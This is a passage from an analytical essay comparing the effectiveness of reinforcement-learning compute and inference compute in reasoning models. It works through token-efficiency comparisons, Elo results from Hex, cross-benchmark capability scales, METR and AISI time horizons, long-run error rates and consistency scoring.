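The base model may have changed between o1 and o3, for instance. Ho and Berg think it "very possible" that o3 was built on GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, the likely base of o1. If a better base accounted for a 1.5x saving out of the total of 3x, RL accounted for only 2x, and the ratio would again be 3.3 instead of 2.1. As Ord points out, comparing public models inflates the apparent RL boost. For a known increase in RL compute, correcting for other improvements would therefore make RL look worse relative to inference, which strengthens Ord's conclusion.

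In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini had needed eight months earlier to reach roughly the same accuracy. Differences in model size and reasoning effort may explain part of the saving, since o4-mini was a small model running at high effort and GPT-5.2 was running at low effort. Epoch AI also notes that developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ignoring these factors and attributing the whole saving to RL would, under Ord's rule, imply that RL compute had grown by 8.6 squared, or 74x.

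Larger models also tend to need fewer tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a test of accuracy and token use since updated with newer models, compares members of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The model with 397 billion parameters scored 67.5 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the one with 9 billion, and its answers were 4.4 times shorter. Du and colleagues also shortened reasoning by interpolating between existing models, which requires no further training.

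Treating close scores as equal can overstate how many tokens a model saves. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5 percent with an average of 28,582 tokens, and Opus 4.7 scored 83 percent with 7,481, a saving of 3.8x if the scores count as equal. The 1.5-point difference is only three of the 200 questions, but scores rise slowly with more tokens at this level. GPT-5.5 needed 2.8 times as many tokens to go from 86 to 90 percent. At that rate, 1.5 points would take about 1.5 times as many tokens, which would reduce the saving to 2.6x. Opus 4.7 also scored 7 points lower than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and 15 points higher in science, although their overall scores are similar. The savings on OckBench are probably larger than on an ordinary test, because Du and colleagues selected the questions on which models' token use varied most.

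Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute when the models differ, because a larger model does more computation per token. The FrontierMath saving was much smaller in cost than in tokens. On OckBench, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to reach nearly the same accuracy, but the whole test cost $4.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $9.50 with GPT-5.4. Prices also depend on profit margins and hardware efficiency, so they don't measure compute exactly either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of a fixed level of performance over time, which is a horizontal comparison in dollars. This price is a sensible measure for a customer choosing a model, but it mixes the effect of RL with even more unrelated causes than a token count does.

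## Measures that do not stop at 100 percent

Some measures of ability have no maximum score, or one far above what current models reach. On such a measure, a researcher could plot performance against RL compute and against inference compute over many orders of magnitude, and neither curve would flatten merely because scores were approaching the maximum. Nobody appears to have published both curves for one language model on a measure of this kind. The closest equivalent comes from a board game.

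### Elo ratings

Chess federations use Elo ratings to compare players who may never have met. The gap between two players' ratings, R_A and R_B, gives the chance that A beats B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

This is the logistic curve for test items with an opponent in place of the problem. Rearranging it gives

ln(odds that A wins) = (R_A − R_B) × ln(10) / 400,

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of log-odds is worth about 174 points. The formula sets no highest rating. If a newcomer beats the champion ten times for every loss, the newcomer's rating is 400 points higher, and the next newcomer can repeat the feat.

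*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Elo to compare training and search in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The players were neural networks trained with AlphaZero, an RL algorithm that learns entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. The search picks better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns from the resulting games. A trained network can also play with more or less search per move, and this search is its inference compute.

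Jones trained about 200 networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play 1,024 games per pairing. To anchor the ratings, Jones assigned zero to perfect play, which MoHex, an existing program, can achieve on boards of this size.

Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo between the levels of random and perfect play, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. They pointed out that when Elo rises linearly with log compute, playing strength, measured in odds, grows as a power of compute.

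Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same is true of a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Jones wondered whether Hex might work similarly, with each program having a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, but considered the similarity a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

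In Jones's Hex experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed to reach a given Elo by a factor of about 15, until there was no search left to remove. One order of magnitude of training therefore replaced log₁₀(15) = 1.18 orders of magnitude of search. Equivalently, matching one order of magnitude of search took about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training, compared with Ord's figure of 2 for o1. At that ratio, matching 100x more search takes only about 50x more training. Jones compared compute at equal Elo, so rescaling the ratings would not change the ratio.

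RL compute was therefore more effective than inference compute in Hex, the reverse of what OpenAI's charts show. I think this is only weak evidence against Ord, because AlphaZero starts from random play, so its RL also has to do what pre-training does for a language model. Jones also took the best network of any size at each level of compute, whereas a single training run followed an S-curve and levelled off. OpenAI's RL plot is more like a single run.

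Ord's million-fold figure for a GPT-sized jump assumes that 100x more training is worth 1,000x more inference, an assumption based partly on Jones. But Jones's rate is 15x more inference for each 10x more training, which compounds to 225x for 100x more training. With the same ratio of 2, which squares the inference multiplier, the figure would fall from a million to about 50,000.

Elo ratings can also reach a ceiling. In Hex, the ceiling is perfect play, which on the 9×9 board is about 2,000 points above random play. If two reasoning models competed on AIME problems, the ratings couldn't separate them once both solved every problem, because every match would be a draw. The ratings also rely on A usually beating C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, so they are meaningless in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

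### Linking easy tests to hard ones

A test with no ceiling can also be assembled from tests that each have one. Ho and colleagues model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is larger when the benchmark's problems are closer together in difficulty. They estimate all three sets of numbers at once by least squares.

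The links between tests come from models scored on more than one. Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy test and model B scores 88 percent. If the test has a slope of 1, B is 2 units more capable than A. Suppose B also scores 12 percent on a hard test with the same slope. The hard test's difficulty is then 2 units above B's capability. If model C scores 50 percent on the hard test, it is 4 units more capable than A, even though A and C have no test in common. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many overlapping scores. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

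The data don't determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark's slope leaves the predicted scores the same, and so does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Anchoring to another benchmark would change the RL and inference slopes by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same. A different curve could change the ratio by stretching one part of the scale more than another, and a straight line fits these scores about as well as the logistic curve.

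On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65, with the last three at their high reasoning settings. The 0.23 difference between o1 and o3 isn't a clean RL slope, because more than RL compute may have changed between them. The paper's list of notable models doesn't include the same OpenAI model at several reasoning settings, so we can't calculate an inference slope from it for comparison.

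The method allows a proper comparison. Ho and colleagues already include the reasoning setting in a model's name, so a developer could enter one model at five thinking budgets and five RL checkpoints at one budget, run all ten on the same tests, and plot their capabilities against compute. The tests would need to be hard enough for the strongest entries. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the scores on them are close to the floor, where the curve is flat.

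A single score also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing software bugs and worse than predicted on a geography test with images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If RL mainly improves mathematics and programming and longer thinking helps more widely, the ratio of the slopes will depend on how many of the tests in the collection cover mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that several capability measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but it cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The finding also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of inference.

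### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In log-odds the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log H − log t),

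where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and its odds halve each time the task length doubles. It then completes 67 percent of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its *80 percent* horizon is one hour.

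METR (2026) put the doubling time of the longest horizon at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling much faster, about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These figures compare models by release date, so they combine the effects of RL, longer thinking, better base models and everything else developers changed.

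The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of inference compute separately. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's 80 percent horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the token limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. The same increase raised the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

In the first of those results, the horizon grew sixfold with 20x more tokens, or about fourfold for every 10x. If Ord's ratio of 2 also held on this scale, 10x more RL compute would have the same effect as 3.2x more tokens and would only double the horizon, whereas it would quadruple the horizon if RL and inference were equally effective. That difference is large enough to be worth testing, and a developer with a set of saved RL checkpoints could do so. AISI has no RL curve to go with its inference figures.

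The measurements would have to be much more precise than some recent ones, though. By early 2026, METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough for the strongest models. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so it would easily contain both a doubling and a quadrupling. A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. AISI ran into the same shortage in separate work, where success rates without a cap of 2.5 million tokens were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

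The token cap causes the opposite distortion, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model AISI tested finished its simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tight cap would therefore make an RL curve too shallow, as it would on AIME.

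Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer measured RL over the first range and inference over the second, RL would seem far more effective than it was. Comparing how much RL compute and how much inference compute it takes to get from one given horizon to another avoids this problem, as it does with accuracy on AIME.

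Errors in the human times affect slopes less than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times could plausibly move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error shifts a curve of log horizon up or down without changing its slope, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects such a bias could exist if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, and has asked METR for the data to check.

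Horizons also depend on the kind of work in the suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added some open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An RL slope measured only on tasks that a program can check would probably be steeper than one measured on open-ended work.

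### Long runs and small error rates

A model that makes few mistakes on short tasks can still differ greatly from its rivals on long ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting that equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon in steps:

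H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5 and 99 percent accuracy per step, this gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier. At 99.9 percent it gives 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the run ten times longer. The same gain from 80 to 80.9 percent lengthens the run only from 3.1 steps to 3.3.

With s fixed at one half, taking logarithms gives

ln H = −ln(−ln p) + ln(ln 2).

The last term is a constant, and the rest is the third log scale that Krajewski and colleagues' formula implies. Converting AIME scores into horizons with this equation would therefore reproduce the slope ratios already calculated on that scale. The conversion makes small improvements near the ceiling easier to see, but it adds no information. New information requires running models on long tasks and seeing where they fail.

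Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could stay accurate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model they tested without written reasoning, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

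Accuracy fell because the errors weren't independent. When the researchers planted wrong totals in a model's history, it made more mistakes at turn 100, and planting more errors increased the effect. Larger models were no less prone to this. The formula's other assumption can fail too, since a model may notice and correct a mistake, which would make the real run longer than the calculated one.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes and made the runs much longer. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn without writing out its working, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. This may be the largest gain from RL and thinking time on any of these measures, but the comparison changes both at once. To separate their effects, someone would have to run R1's training checkpoints on the task with a fixed number of tokens.

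Among the stronger models, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If each model completed runs of that length half the time, with constant accuracy per step, that accuracy would be about 99.97 percent for GPT-5 and 99.84 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. A 30-problem test is far too small to detect a difference of 0.13 points.

### Scoring for consistency

A stricter scoring rule can also reveal differences between models near the ceiling, without harder problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

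If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six right answers give 100 percent. Five give 5/15, or 33 percent, four give 7 percent, and three or fewer give zero. One wrong answer in six therefore costs 17 points on the ordinary score and 67 on this one. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four results together, so a model needs 16 right answers out of 16.

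The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the family score. The last column of the table is a new calculation of what the family score would be if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
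| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter score. Both scores are calculated from the same answers, so the wider gap isn't evidence of a bigger difference in ability.

All four models did far better than independence predicts, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times. Errors on different questions were much closer to independent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, multiplying the average pass^4 for single questions by itself four times predicts a family score of 77.4 percent, 3 points below the actual score. The formula for long runs should therefore work better for a chain of varied steps than for one step repeated many times, at least when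 earlier errors don't cause later ones.

Kelly and colleagues also varied the amount of thinking. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family score from 63.1 to 80.5 percent, while the chance of at least one right answer among the 16 stayed close to 100 percent at both settings. Nearly all of that gain came from questions posed in text and symbols. The score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, while the score on visual questions rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points overall from the extra effort. These comparisons could be the start of an inference curve, but they include only two or three effort settings per model and no RL checkpoints.

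Requiring all 16 answers in a family to be right shifts the steep part of the curve, but scores are still limited to between 0 and 100 percent. If the answers were independent, a model would need about 96 percent accuracy on a single try to score 50 percent on the family measure. Under the same assumption, o1's climb from 20 to 80 percent on AIME would have looked like a climb from zero to 3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 98.3 percent on the mathematical and algorithmic families under this stricter scoring, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on them.
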